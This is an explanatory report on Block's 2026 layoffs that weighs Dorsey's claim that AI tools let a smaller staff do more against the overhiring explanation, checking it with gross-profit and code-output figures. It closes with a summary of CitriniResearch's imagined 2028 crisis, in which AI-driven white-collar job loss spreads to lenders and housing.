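# Block's layoffs and the fear of an "AI jobs apocalypse" in early 2026

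## How fear of mass white-collar job loss grew in February and March 2026

On 26 February 2026 Block, the American payments company that runs Square and Cash App, announced that it would shrink from more than 10,000 employees to just under 6,000. Jack Dorsey, its co-founder and chief executive, said that AI tools now let a much smaller team do more. Four days earlier CitriniResearch (2026), a small investment research firm, had published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an imagined history of the near future in which AI has taken over so much office work by June 2028 that American unemployment stands at 10.2 percent. Many commentators saw the layoffs as the start of this scenario. Within days journalists were writing of a "jobpocalypse" or an "AI jobs apocalypse", meaning sudden and lasting job loss among office workers.

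### Unemployment and white-collar work

White-collar workers, or knowledge workers, are employees paid mainly for office, professional or technical work, though definitions vary. CitriniResearch classed half of US employment as white-collar and attributed about three quarters of discretionary consumer spending to those workers. InvestorPlace's *Block’s Layoffs Reveal the Dark Side of the AI Economy*, a March 2026 newsletter article, uses "knowledge economy" for any industry "where people are paid to think" and puts its workforce in the tens of millions.

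The unemployment rate is the share of the labor force that is out of work and looking for a job. The labor force includes only people who have a job or are looking for one, so people who do neither are not counted in the rate.

A layoff can hurt the people who lose their jobs without noticeably changing the unemployment rate. In a town with a labor force of 1,000, of whom 42 are unemployed, the rate is 4.2 percent, close to the US rate in early 2026. If an employer lays off ten people and all ten look for work but find none, 52 people are unemployed and the rate rises to 5.2 percent. If all ten soon start new jobs, the rate returns to 4.2 percent, even if the new jobs pay half as much. If all ten retire or give up looking, the labor force falls to 990 and the rate hardly moves, since 42 out of 990 is 4.24 percent.

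Block's layoffs were also small relative to the US labor force of roughly 170 million. If all 4,000 people laid off had lived in the United States and stayed out of work, they would have added about 0.002 of a percentage point to the national unemployment rate. Citadel Securities (2026) put that rate at 4.28 percent in February. Reaching Citrini's 10.2 percent would take about ten million more unemployed people, or some 2,500 layoffs as large as Block's with nobody finding another job. Block's layoffs alarmed people because other companies might do the same.

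Economists also distinguish cyclical from structural unemployment. Cyclical unemployment rises when the economy shrinks and falls when it recovers. Restaurants, for example, laid off staff in 2020 and hired again once customers returned. Structural unemployment lasts because employers no longer want the jobs or the skills. InvestorPlace gives the example of an employer that cuts a 50-person team to 30 and never rebuilds it because AI does the rest of the work. InvestorPlace and CitriniResearch expected structural losses. In the first months, the two kinds of unemployment look identical in the statistics, which count unemployed people the same way whatever the cause. Economists can distinguish them only by whether employers later hire again, and in March 2026 it was too early to know.

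### The warnings before Block

Executives had already been predicting mass white-collar job losses. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. Jim Farley, head of Ford, said it would eliminate half of all white-collar jobs in the United States.

By the start of 2026, the technology behind such predictions had improved, especially in programming. A coding agent is an AI program that takes a goal in ordinary language, then writes, runs and corrects the code itself over many steps. CitriniResearch wrote that these agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, had improved sharply in late 2025. It estimated that a competent developer could now use them to copy the core of a mid-sized software company's product in weeks. Anton Korinek, an economist who studies the effects of advanced AI,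 told Angelo (2026), in *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff*, that the effect on jobs in 2025 was "still quite ambiguous" but that AI's abilities had advanced rapidly in the previous few months. They have continued to advance since. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models can complete tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, succeeding half the time. In March 2025, the equivalent figure was about one hour.

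Amazon made the year's first very large layoff in January, when it told staff it would cut about 16,000 roles (Amazon, 2026). It had said in October 2025 that it would cut about 14,000 corporate roles. Amazon said the January cuts were meant to reduce layers, increase ownership and remove bureaucracy. The company was nevertheless linked to AI job losses, partly because its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had said in 2025 that it would probably need fewer people as AI automated tasks. After Block's announcement, Daily Maverick listed Amazon first among companies that had "cited AI as a material factor" in large cuts, but Amazon's January message did not mention AI.

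Elon Musk said at Davos in the same month that AI matching or exceeding human intelligence could arrive within the year. In early February Anthropic and OpenAI launched agents for businesses that could do much of what companies pay software suppliers for, and investors sold software shares heavily. Analysts called the sell-off the "SaaSpocalypse", after "software as a service", or programs that customers rent. Matt Shumer, an AI researcher, then published a widely shared essay comparing the moment to February 2020, just before the pandemic reached America.

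Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, gave the most specific deadline. He said that "most of those tasks will be fully automated" by AI within 12 to 18 months, referring to the work of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people. *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (Angelo, 2026) reported his remarks to the Financial Times on 13 February, and The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes them. Microsoft gains if customers believe him, because it sells Copilot, an AI assistant for this kind of work, and has invested billions in OpenAI and Anthropic.

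Suleyman was talking about tasks. Two weeks later Angelo made the warning much broader, describing it as one that white-collar workers had a year to 18 months before widespread job displacement. An employer who automates most of a worker's tasks may dismiss the worker, or may assign more cases, more clients or different duties. In his earlier article, Angelo had noted that AI had so far affected professional services only slightly, citing a 2025 Thomson Reuters report in which lawyers, accountants and auditors were trying it out on specific tasks such as document review.

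### Citrini's essay and the market fall

Citrini Research published its essay on Sunday 22 February. James van Geelen, a former Los Angeles paramedic, founded the firm in 2023. It publishes investment research on the newsletter platform Substack, where it became the top finance publication after picking early investments in AI and weight-loss drugs, according to *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recounts that van Geelen was warning of trouble for white-collar workers as early as April 2025, and that he has said his own portfolio gained more than 200 percent from May 2023. The idea for the essay came from Alap Shah of LOTUS, whom Citrini credits as co-author.

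The essay is written as a memo from June 2028, in which dismissed workers spend less and companies under financial pressure buy more AI and dismiss more workers. The preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". Its readers were largely investors, and it ends with an invitation to check how much of their portfolios depends on assumptions that AI could overturn.

US share prices fell on Monday 23 February. WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026) listed President Trump's latest tariffs as the first reason and AI as the second, and NBC Palm Springs (2026) also named both. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that Citrini's essay, which it called "a self-published work of fiction", might account for part of the week's decline. The essay added a story and a number to an existing worry, but it can hardly explain the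 whole decline, because investors had been selling the shares of supposed AI losers well before Citrini published it. *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026) described a sharp fall in such shares on 12 February.

Citadel Securities, the billionaire Ken Griffin's trading firm, published a reply on 24 February. Frank Flight, who wrote it, pointed out that job postings for software engineers were up 11 percent on the year and that daily use of AI at work looked "unexpectedly stable". The firm addressed the note to institutional clients and stated that it was not investment research, but it cites figures that anyone can look up.

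More public figures issued warnings. Andrew Yang, the former presidential candidate, said millions of white-collar workers would lose their jobs within 18 months. Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, said society should start preparing for job displacement. Dimon's warning was much milder, but Angelo counted both men as agreeing with Suleyman.

### Block's announcement and the "turning point"

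Block earns its money from payments and lending. Square handles card payments for shops and restaurants and sells them software, while Cash App lets people send, spend and borrow money. Both now include AI assistants. Dorsey, who also co-founded Twitter, explained the cut in Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* and predicted that within a year most companies would "reach the same conclusion" and reorganize in a similar way. This prediction did more than the cut itself to make the restructuring a national story.

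Dorsey had his own reasons to explain the layoffs this way. His letter to shareholders was partly a sales pitch, and in it he promised that Block would be worth far more as a smaller, "intelligence-native" company. Axios' *Dorsey's radical workforce reset may embolden CEOs* (2026) noted that the shares had lost more than 16 percent over the previous year, which put him under pressure to change something. The shares jumped on news of the layoffs, though Dorsey denied that the company's financial performance was the reason for them.

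Several people immediately called Block's layoffs a turning point. Clara Shih, a former executive at Meta and Salesforce, wrote that "Square is just the beginning" in a post that Landymore quotes in *The AI Jobs Apocalypse Is Starting to Feel Real*. Korinek said the layoffs "may be the beginning of a new trend", since competition could push other companies to follow once a few had started. An InvestorPlace article went further and declared that Dorsey had "fired the starting gun".

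These commentators saw two ways that mass layoffs could happen. In the first, AI can do the work, and any company that keeps its staff will lose to rivals with lower costs. In the second, executives copy Block because investors rewarded it. Axios argued that Wall Street's approval gave other chief executives permission, or even an incentive, to consider the same step. In American Banker's *Is Block the first domino for AI-spurred layoffs?*, Aaron Press, a research director at the market research firm IDC, said he feared companies would cut first and claim that AI would make up the difference, with no real idea how. People would lose their jobs in both cases, but in the second, employers that cut too many might have to hire again, so the layoffs need not lead to structural unemployment.

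InvestorPlace publishes free and paid investment newsletters. Its chief technology analyst, Luke Lango, edits the paid newsletter *Innovation Investor*, and InvestorPlace claims more than 250,000 readers for his research. The Block article appeared in *Hypergrowth Investing*, a free newsletter that carries his name. The article used Block as a model for the wider economy and forecast US unemployment of 8 to 13 percent. It then told readers that the owners of AI infrastructure would win whatever happened to workers, and ended by offering a way to invest in OpenAI before it goes public. The forecast leads into a sales pitch, which is a reason to check the arithmetic but doesn't make it wrong.

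Others doubted from the start that Block's layoffs were a sign of mass job losses from AI. Sanjay Sakhrani, an analyst at the investment bank Keefe, Bruyette and Woods, told American Banker in the week after the cut that "AI-driven job displacement will be an evolution, not a revolution". He thought Block's move reflected its own circumstances and leadership. The economist Claudia Sahm made a similar objection on 4 March in *Jack Dorsey Is Wrong, Pro-Worker AI Is Possible* (2026), rejecting Dorsey's forecast because she thought Block does not resemble the tens of millions of other American businesses. Bloomberg's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) reported on 1 March, three days after the announcement, that some suspected Block of AI washing, the practice of presenting cuts made for other reasons as the result of AI.

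The unemployment rate was 4.3 percent in January, about half a point higher than in late 2023, according to a commentary published in Egypt Independent. A rise of that size is consistent with a slow cooling of the labor market and cannot by itself show whether AI contributed. People who expected a wave of white-collar job loss relied instead on Dorsey's account of his own company, Citrini's scenario, InvestorPlace's calculation, a few days of share price movements, and lists of companies that had connected layoffs with AI.

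## The company case: Block's cut, its stated reasons and its results

Dorsey announced the layoffs in a letter to shareholders and in a note to staff that he also posted on X. In the note, quoted in eWeek's *More Tech Layoffs* (2026), he called the cut "one of the hardest decisions in the history of our company". He told shareholders that more than 4,000 people were "being asked to leave or entering into consultation". The total evidently includes people outside the United States, since employers in some countries must consult staff before dismissing them. Block was profitable and growing at the time. Its gross profit (revenue minus the direct costs of its services) rose 17 percent in 2025 to $10.36 billion.

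Block's *Form 8-K* (2026), filed that day with the US securities regulator, put the cut at more than 40 percent of its workforce and the cost at $450 million to $500 million. Block expected to spend most of that on notice periods, severance and benefits, and to largely complete the plan by the end of June. It said the plan was meant to "better align our organizational structure with our operating model and strategic priorities". The filing mentions AI only in the attached letter and the risk warnings. Companies use language like the quoted wording for all sorts of layoffs, so it is weak evidence about the motive.

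*Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (Estrada, 2026) lists the severance terms. People who left received 20 weeks of base salary plus a week for each year at Block, six months of health coverage and $5,000. They kept their work devices, and their share awards continued to vest through May.

Dorsey made the cut all at once rather than in stages, telling staff that repeated rounds of layoffs are "destructive to morale, to focus, and to the trust" of customers and shareholders, as quoted in *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again* on the entertainment news site Baller Alert. Amrita Ahuja, then Block's finance chief and chief operating officer, told Estrada that leaders had weighed one "bold, decisive" restructuring against a series of smaller ones and chose the first partly to protect morale. She said top executives had not set a percentage. Managers planned their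 own cuts, but had to ensure that Block could keep its platforms reliable, maintain its compliance and risk controls, and still develop new products.

Dorsey thought most companies were late to see what AI made possible, and he preferred to act "honestly and on our own terms" before he was forced to. He predicted that the majority of them would follow Block within a year, by late February 2027. The prediction will be hard to check even then, because he did not say how deep a cut would count or whether he included small businesses. Ahuja was more careful a week later. She agreed that this was "where the world is headed" but expected companies to get there at different speeds, depending on how much they had experimented with AI.

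### What the tools could do in February

Block's best-known internal tool is Goose, an AI agent that it began developing in early 2024. Goose lets large language models carry out tasks, such as drafting emails or running a sequence of routine steps, rather than only answer questions. Ahuja said in March 2026 that the company had been using it for about 18 months. Block has released Goose as open source, so other companies can run it too.

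On the February earnings call, Ahuja said that each of Block's engineers was shipping over 40 percent more production code (the code that runs in the live product) than in September. She said a small team using coding agents had finished engineering work in a fraction of the weeks it would once have taken. She gave Estrada the example of a risk underwriting model, used to decide whom to lend to, which had previously taken a full quarter to build.

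A 40 percent gain in five months is large, but it would not by itself have justified the cut. If every employee at Block had become 40 percent more productive, the company could have done the same work with 1/1.4, or 71 percent, of its staff, a cut of 29 percent. To do the same work after cutting 40 percent of its staff, Block needed the remaining employees to become 67 percent more productive. The 40 percent gain also covers only engineers. Ahuja offered no equivalent figure for customer support, compliance or marketing.

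Dorsey was therefore relying partly on improvements still to come. He wrote that these tools' abilities were "compounding faster every week". Ahuja told analysts that some automation projects were nearly complete while others were at an earlier stage. She also acknowledged to Estrada that the remaining employees would have more work in the near term, which implies that AI had not yet taken over everything the 4,000 people did.

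Executives supplied all of these figures, and employees' accounts of the tools are much scarcer. Fortune (2026) reported on a woman who joined Block to build AI and lost her job weeks later. Her dismissal is hard to reconcile with the idea that Block was removing routine work and keeping the people who automate it, although one case could have many explanations.

### The overhiring explanation

Critics said Block was instead correcting for having hired too many people during the pandemic. The company, then called Square, had 3,835 employees in 2019. By late 2023, after buying the buy-now-pay-later lender Afterpay and a majority stake in the music service Tidal, it had about 13,000. Dorsey wrote at the time that the growth of the company "has far outpaced the growth of our business and revenue".

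Dorsey started cutting jobs at Block long before he gave AI as the reason. Baller Alert counts about 1,000 layoffs in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025. Fortune (2024) reported that he had also capped headcount, closed Cash App in the United Kingdom and, that autumn, eliminated every product management and product marketing job at Tidal, telling staff there to "build like a startup again". Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) dates Block's restructuring to 2024 and links it to the company's lagging share price.

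By late November 2025 Block had fewer than 11,000 employees. On 7 February 2026 Fortune (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that up to 10 percent of them could lose their jobs in a business overhaul. That would have been at most 1,100 people. Nineteen days later Dorsey announced a cut about four times as large. Senior managers may have planned the larger cut all along and told few people, since Ahuja said that "this was not an overnight decision" and called it the result of two years' work. Either way, Block was preparing to cut some staff before Dorsey made his public case about AI, so it would be wrong to attribute all 4,000 job cuts to AI.

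Dorsey conceded part of the criticism. He wrote on X that Block "over-hired during COVID", partly because it had built separate organizations for Square and Cash App, and said he had corrected this in 2024. But he thought blaming overhiring alone "misses all the complexity", because Block had meanwhile expanded into lending, banking and buy-now-pay-later and wanted to become more efficient. Ahuja went further, telling Estrada "I don't think this is about bloat" and inviting skeptics to "look at the data".

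### Gross profit per employee

She was referring to gross profit per employee, Block's preferred measure of efficiency. It was about $500,000 in 2019 and stayed close to that as the company grew to 13,000 people. It then rose to about $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025. If Block met its targets, the figure would be about $2 million in 2026.

The strongest part of Ahuja's argument is that gross profit per employee stayed flat up to 2023, when it ought to have fallen if Block had hired thousands of people with nothing useful to do. But software companies usually expect the figure to rise as they grow, because a payment system does not need twice the staff to serve twice the customers. Block more than tripled its workforce without earning more from each employee, so it may well have hired too many people, which is close to what Dorsey wrote in 2023.

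Gross profit per employee rose after 2023 partly because of the earlier layoffs. From 2024 to 2025 it grew by about a third, while total gross profit grew by 17 percent, so roughly half of the increase came from having fewer employees.

The target of $2 million in gross profit per employee depends even more heavily on the smaller headcount. The table uses round headcounts of 10,000 before the cut and 6,000 after it, along with Block's reported gross profit for 2025 and the $12.2 billion it forecast for 2026 when it announced the layoffs.

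| Gross profit | With 10,000 employees | With 6,000 employees |
|---|---|---|
| 2025: $10.36 billion | $1.04 million each | $1.73 million each |
| 2026 forecast: $12.2 billion | $1.22 million each | $2.03 million each |

If a company dismisses 40 percent of its staff and its gross profit stays the same, gross profit per employee immediately rises by 67 percent, because 1/0.6 is 1.67. The increase is the same whether AI has taken over the work, the remaining staff do it in the evenings, or it is no longer done. Block's forecast growth of 18 percent accounts for the rest of the doubling, because 1.67 × 1.18 is 1.97. With the same growth and no layoffs, gross profit per employee would have risen to only $1.22 million.

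So the doubling cannot show whether Dorsey or his critics are right. Gross profit itself is more informative, because it could have fallen if Block had laid off people it needed.

### Growth before and after the cut

Block's forecast for its 2026 gross profit rose after the layoffs. In November 2025, when it still had more than 10,000 employees, Block told investors to expect about $12 billion, according to Fintool, a financial information site. A year later, with fewer than 6,000 employees, it forecast $12.63 billion, about 5 percent more, according to *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026).

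The next table shows the quarterly results. The figures up to the first quarter of 2026 come from Block's letters, and the third-quarter total comes from Baller Alert. The second-quarter figure is the $12.63 billion minus the other three quarters.

| Quarter | Gross profit | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $2.29 billion | 9% |
| Q2 2025 | $2.54 billion | 14% |
| Q3 2025 | $2.66 billion | 18% |
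| Q4 2025 | $2.87 billion | 24% |
| Q1 2026 (cut announced 26 February) | $2.91 billion | 27% |
| Q2 2026 | about $3.16 billion | about 25% |
| Q3 2026 | $3.24 billion | 22% |
| Q4 2026 (forecast) | $3.32 billion | just over 15% |

Block's growth accelerated for a year before the layoffs and has slowed since. The slowdown is weak evidence that the cut did harm, because each quarter of 2026 is compared with a stronger quarter of 2025. The change is slight in dollars. Quarterly gross profit rose by about $370 million between the first and third quarters of 2025 and by about $330 million between the same quarters of 2026. The first quarter of 2026 is also a poor test, since two thirds of it had passed before Dorsey announced the layoffs.

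Much of the growth came from lending, which was already expanding fast. In the last quarter of 2025 Cash App Borrow, which makes small short-term loans, lent more than three times as much as a year earlier. The letter attached to Block's *Form 8-K* (2026) of 7 May shows that Financial Solutions, the category that includes Borrow, accounted for $436 million, or 70 percent, of the $619 million increase in first-quarter gross profit. Its share of the increase in the previous quarter was 68 percent. By the third quarter, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026), consumer lending had grown 40 percent to $19 billion.

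Once its software exists, a lender can quickly increase its gross profit by making more loans, with few extra staff. It also takes on losses, which Block records as an operating expense rather than deducting them from gross profit. Shaju and Srivastava put the losses on loans, transactions and other consumer debts at $601.7 million in the third quarter, up 65.6 percent. Deducting them in both years lowers gross profit growth from 22 percent to about 15 percent. Ahuja said repayment on Borrow was strong, and some increase in losses is normal when a lender grows this fast. Still, gross profit per employee includes the income from Block's loans but not the losses on loans that customers never repay.

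The wider economy also helped. The US economy grew in the third quarter at its fastest pace in a year and consumers kept spending, which benefits a payments company regardless of its headcount.

Adjusted operating income, which excludes restructuring costs, legal provisions and a few other items, grew faster than gross profit, rising from $480 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $923 million a year later. 24/7 Wall St. attributed this almost entirely to lending, and the figures largely support that. Gross profit rose by about $580 million and losses by about $240 million, which together account for $340 million of the $443 million improvement. The other $100 million or so must have come from lower spending on everything else, including salaries.

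Block expects the restructuring to save $800 million to $900 million a year, or more than $200 million a quarter, but it seems to have spent a good part of that elsewhere. Its adjusted sales and marketing spending, for instance, rose 22 percent in the first quarter. 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), a report from a Taiwanese business outlet, noted that product development spending fell 11 percent in the third quarter while gross profit grew, and concluded that AI and automation were making up for the lost workers. But 11 percent is a small saving for a company that has shed 40 percent of its staff. When product development spending fell by a similar amount in the first quarter, Block said it had spent less on personnel and more on software and cloud computing, so some of the money it once paid to employees now goes to suppliers.

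The restructuring had cost $495 million by the end of September, near the top of the range Block gave in February. If Block saves as much as it projected, the savings will cover this cost in about seven months. Block's accounts show charges of $852 million in the first quarter and $435 million in the third, but both include provisions for legal disputes, which made up most of the third-quarter charge.

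### Code output and reliability

Some kinds of damage are slow to show up in gross profit. A payments company keeps collecting fees from products it built years ago, and if too few engineers are left to maintain them, customers may not be affected for a long time. Outages, faults and delays are better early signs.

Block reported that by mid-April each engineer was making more than 2.5 times as many changes to production code as in January. It said the rate of incidents following a change was more than 70 percent lower in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and more than 40 percent lower than in the last quarter of 2025. The company also reported that an internal tool called Builderbot was making 15 percent of production code changes, with a person deciding only whether to release them, and that Builderbot and other AI tools reviewed over 90 percent of proposed changes in the first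 half of April.

The code figure compares two different groups of people, because the layoffs fell between January and April. If the engineers who left were the ones who wrote the least code, the average would have gone up without anyone working faster. But if engineering lost 40 percent of its people, like the company as a whole, this effect could have raised the average to at most 1.67 times its earlier level, even if those who left had written no code. For the average to reach 2.5 times, the engineers who stayed would also have had to make about 50 percent more changes each. The departures could explain more of the increase if Block cut engineering more deeply than other departments, but they don't explain the 40 percent rise between September and February, which came before the large cut.

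The number of code changes is also only a rough measure of useful work, because AI tools make it easy to produce many small edits. Block has not shown how much of the new code its customers would notice or pay for.

The incident rate also needs care because it measures faults per change, and there may now be more changes. If 40 percent fewer engineers each made 2.5 times as many changes, total changes would rise by half. If the incident rate then fell by 40 percent, the number of incidents would be only 10 percent lower. Most of the improvement over the previous year also came before the layoffs could have affected it, and Block credited the improvement to a general effort on reliability as well as to AI. Even on this cautious reading, the company was producing more code in April without an increase in faults, and it reported that the incident rate had kept falling in the two months after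 the announcement.

Block has continued to hire in some areas. Ahuja said in March that there was no hard cap on headcount and that she expected to hire in sales and AI engineering. The company enlarged its field sales team in the United States and abroad in the first quarter. Block had started this expansion in 2025, so it does not show that managers regretted the cut and began refilling the eliminated jobs.

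### The cuts of November 2026

On 4 November, the day after it reported its third-quarter results, Block told more employees that it was eliminating their jobs. Business Insider saw the message, and Baller Alert summarized its report three days later. According to the message, the cuts affected Customer Operations, Risk Operations, and Learning and Content Operations, at both Square and Cash App. Block did not disclose how many people would lose their jobs and declined to comment.

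Severance was less generous this time. US employees were eligible for at least seven weeks of pay plus a week for each year of service. Those who signed a separation agreement could also receive 90 days of pay without working, three months of health insurance premiums and $5,000.

In February Dorsey had argued for a single cut, saying that repeated cuts destroy trust, and had presented the smaller company as the finished design. Block laid off more people eight months later, in November. This was a new decision, because Block considered the February restructuring complete by the end of June. The November layoffs included risk staff, although Ahuja had named risk and compliance among the things that managers had to protect. Risk Operations may not be the team that decides on loans, and loan losses rose before these layoffs, so the layoffs cannot have caused that rise.

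Block's explanation also changed in the November message, which described "using better tools to handle routine tasks" and moving people to more complex work, without mentioning AI. But this is still closer to an ordinary account of automation than anything in the February letter. Answering customers and checking suspicious transactions involve a lot of repetition, and Block had reported in May that Builderbot was automating support. If the November message is accurate, these cuts may be a clearer case of AI replacing workers than the much larger ones that made the news.

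Dorsey has also explained the February layoffs in terms of management. Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026), published on a Spanish news site on 5 December, reports him saying that Block's chain of command had been slowing down information and that he wanted fewer bosses. This is compatible with his original promise of a company that would "decide faster, ship faster, and learn faster". An AI system that can read a company's code, documents and decisions might do some of middle managers' work of passing news up and instructions down. But executives were flattening hierarchies long before such systems existed, and Amazon gave reducing layers as a reason for its January layoffs without mentioning AI. Dorsey's emphasis on the chain of command therefore makes his cut look more like a reorganization that he might have wanted anyway.

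### How much one company can show

Block has now run for eight months with fewer than 6,000 people. In that time it has earned more than it planned to earn with its old workforce and, by its own account, introduced fewer faults per change. Anyone who predicted in February that the company would stop functioning was wrong. The results show that Block could do without the people it dismissed, at least for this long, but it is harder to establish why.

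AI may be doing the work of the employees Block laid off. Some of them may have had too little to do, as the overhiring account implies. The people who stayed may be working harder, as Ahuja expected them to in the short term. Block may also have stopped doing some work, as Dorsey promised "extreme focus" on four areas of development in his letter. Each of these explanations would produce the same rise in gross profit per employee, and all of them could be true at once in different departments.

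Telling them apart would require a comparison, most obviously with payments companies that adopted the same tools and kept their staff. If those companies grew faster than Block or launched more products, that would suggest the people Block dismissed had been useful. Goose is free for anyone to use, so such companies could exist. Within Block, it would help to know whether teams that adopted AI early lost more people than those that adopted it late, or who now does the work of a team that has gone. Block's February and May letters do not break down the 4,000 jobs by department or task.

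Block's own past is a partial comparison that favors the skeptics. The company went from about 13,000 employees in late 2023 to fewer than 11,000 two years later, and its growth picked up throughout 2025. It could therefore grow while reducing its workforce before its tools were as capable as they became in 2026, so continued growth after a larger cut does not need a new explanation. But Block was already using Goose for part of that period, and cutting 40 percent of its workforce at once is a far harder test than losing perhaps 2,000 people over two years.

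AI systems improved a great deal between February and November, above all at programming, so a cut that went beyond what the tools could do in February may have become workable by autumn. Block's good third-quarter results therefore support Dorsey's bet on how fast AI would improve more strongly than they support his claim about what it could already do when he made the decision.

The most defensible reading is that AI was one cause among several. It probably mattered most in engineering, where Block has published numbers showing gains too large to attribute entirely to which employees left. For most other departments, the only evidence is the word of executives, who had reasons to prefer this explanation to admitting that they had hired badly. Nobody outside Block, and perhaps nobody inside it, can calculate how many of the 4,000 jobs would have survived without Goose and the coding agents.

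In August, Adams (2026) reported in *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* that Dorsey said Block was developing products faster after the cut and that other businesses could copy the strategy. By November he was selling Block's internal AI tools to other companies through a product called Builderlab, which gave him another reason to promote his account. Block expects the fourth quarter to be the first in which it earns revenue directly from AI tools.

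Copying Block may be harder than Dorsey suggests. In the May letter he described remote work as an advantage because it gives Block a written record of its decisions, designs and code that AI can learn from and act on. A hospital, a law firm or a chain of shops keeps much less of its work in that form. Block also sells software, whose sales can grow without many more staff, and much of its recent growth came from loans that an automated system approves. These features make Block one of the easier companies to run with AI in place of office workers, so it is a weak guide to what most companies could do by February 2027.

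## The written scenario: Citrini Research's imagined crisis of 2028

Block's results cannot show what would happen if thousands of other companies copied it. CitriniResearch imagined one outcome in *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which follows job losses from software companies through shops, lenders and insurers to the housing market.

The essay's imaginary memo to investors is dated 30 June 2028. By then the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38 percent from its peak in October 2026. The memo is full of made-up headlines attributed to real outlets such as Bloomberg and Reuters. Alap Shah, who supplied the idea, is an AI entrepreneur and investor in Florida and a former Citadel analyst, according to eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI*.

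CitriniResearch labeled the essay a scenario rather than a prediction, but its founder, James van Geelen, later gave it a probability of 10 to 15 percent in a podcast interview on 28 February, Odd Lots' *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026). The scenario has about six steps. If he meant that all six would happen, his estimate implies that each step was likely, with a probability of roughly 70 percent once the earlier ones had occurred (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12).

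### From coding agents to mortgages

Companies that sell software to other businesses suffer first. By the summer of 2026, coding agents are so good that customers can threaten to build their own versions. One supplier expects to raise its price by 5 percent, but the purchasing manager at a large customer mentions that he has been talking to OpenAI and gets a 30 percent discount. In October, ServiceNow, which sells software for managing office work, reports slower growth and cuts 15 percent of its staff. It charges by the user, so customers that lay off 15 percent of their employees also cancel 15 percent of their licenses. Citrini Research expects the companies most threatened by AI to adopt it fastest, because their share prices have collapsed and their boards want action.

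By early 2027 consumers have shopping agents, AI programs that compare prices and buy things in the background. Many businesses lose the income they made from customers who didn't bother to compare. Insurers had earned 15 to 20 percent of premiums from customers who renewed without looking elsewhere. In large cities the commission for a homebuyer's real estate agent drops from 2.5–3 percent of the price to less than 1 percent. New delivery apps pass nearly the whole delivery fee to drivers and undercut DoorDash. Shopping agents avoid the 2 to 3 percent fee on card payments by using stablecoins, digital currencies whose value is tied to an ordinary currency such as the dollar.

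Meanwhile, white-collar layoffs spread. The essay describes a Salesforce product manager who loses a $180,000-a-year job, looks for work for six months and ends up driving for Uber for $45,000. People like her push down pay for existing drivers, and professionals who still have jobs save more in case they are next. High earners can live on their savings for two or three quarters, which delays the fall in spending. The economy is in recession by the second quarter of 2027.

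CitriniResearch writes that this loop of layoffs, weaker sales and further spending on AI, which it calls the displacement spiral, has "no natural brake". It uses the term "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but "never circulates through the real economy". Its example is a cluster of AI chips in North Dakota that does the work of 10,000 office workers in Manhattan but buys nothing.

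The crisis then spreads to lenders. Private credit funds, which lend investors' money outside the banking system, have lent heavily to software companies on the assumption that customers would renew every year. These loans start to default in the third quarter of 2027. The largest is a $5 billion loan to Zendesk, which makes customer service software that AI agents have made unnecessary. The funds could normally wait out such losses, because their investors cannot withdraw money early. But investment firms such as Apollo and KKR own life insurers, and have put the savings of annuity holders into the same kind of loan. Regulators make the insurers hold more capital against these loans, so the insurers have to raise money or sell assets in a falling market. Share prices crash in November 2027.

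The crisis reaches housing last. Americans owe about $13 trillion on their mortgages, and lenders made those loans assuming that borrowers would keep earning about as much as before. By June 2028, home values have fallen 11 percent in a year in San Francisco and 9 percent in Seattle, and some borrowers with excellent credit are missing payments. CitriniResearch's memo ends without a full mortgage crisis. Delinquencies are still well below their 2008 level, and a collapse later in 2028 is only a possibility.

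### Where the $30 million goes

CitriniResearch explains why companies would keep buying AI in a recession with the example of a firm that replaces some of its staff.

| Annual spending | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | $100 million | $70 million | −$30 million |
| AI | $5 million | $20 million | +$15 million |
| Total | $105 million | $90 million | −$15 million |

AI suppliers receive half of the $30 million that employees lose. The firm can keep the other half as profit or use it to lower prices. Elsewhere CitriniResearch writes that "every dollar saved on headcount" went into AI, but in this example only half of the savings do.

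The effect on total spending depends on what the recipients do with the money. The economist Alex Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, assumes that workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar of income and owners spend 20 cents. At those rates, dismissed employees who find no other income spend $27 million less. If the AI suppliers spend all of their $15 million on chips, electricity, buildings and staff, and the firm's owners spend $3 million of their $15 million and save the rest, total spending falls by $9 million. That $9 million becomes additional savings, and if somebody borrows it to build a factory or a house, total spending does not fall.

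If competitors force the firm to pass its $15 million on to customers through lower prices, customers who spend 90 cents of each dollar they save will buy $13.5 million more of other things, and total spending will rise by $1.5 million. In CitriniResearch's scenario, prices fall throughout the economy as shopping agents drive out middlemen, so this case fits much of it.

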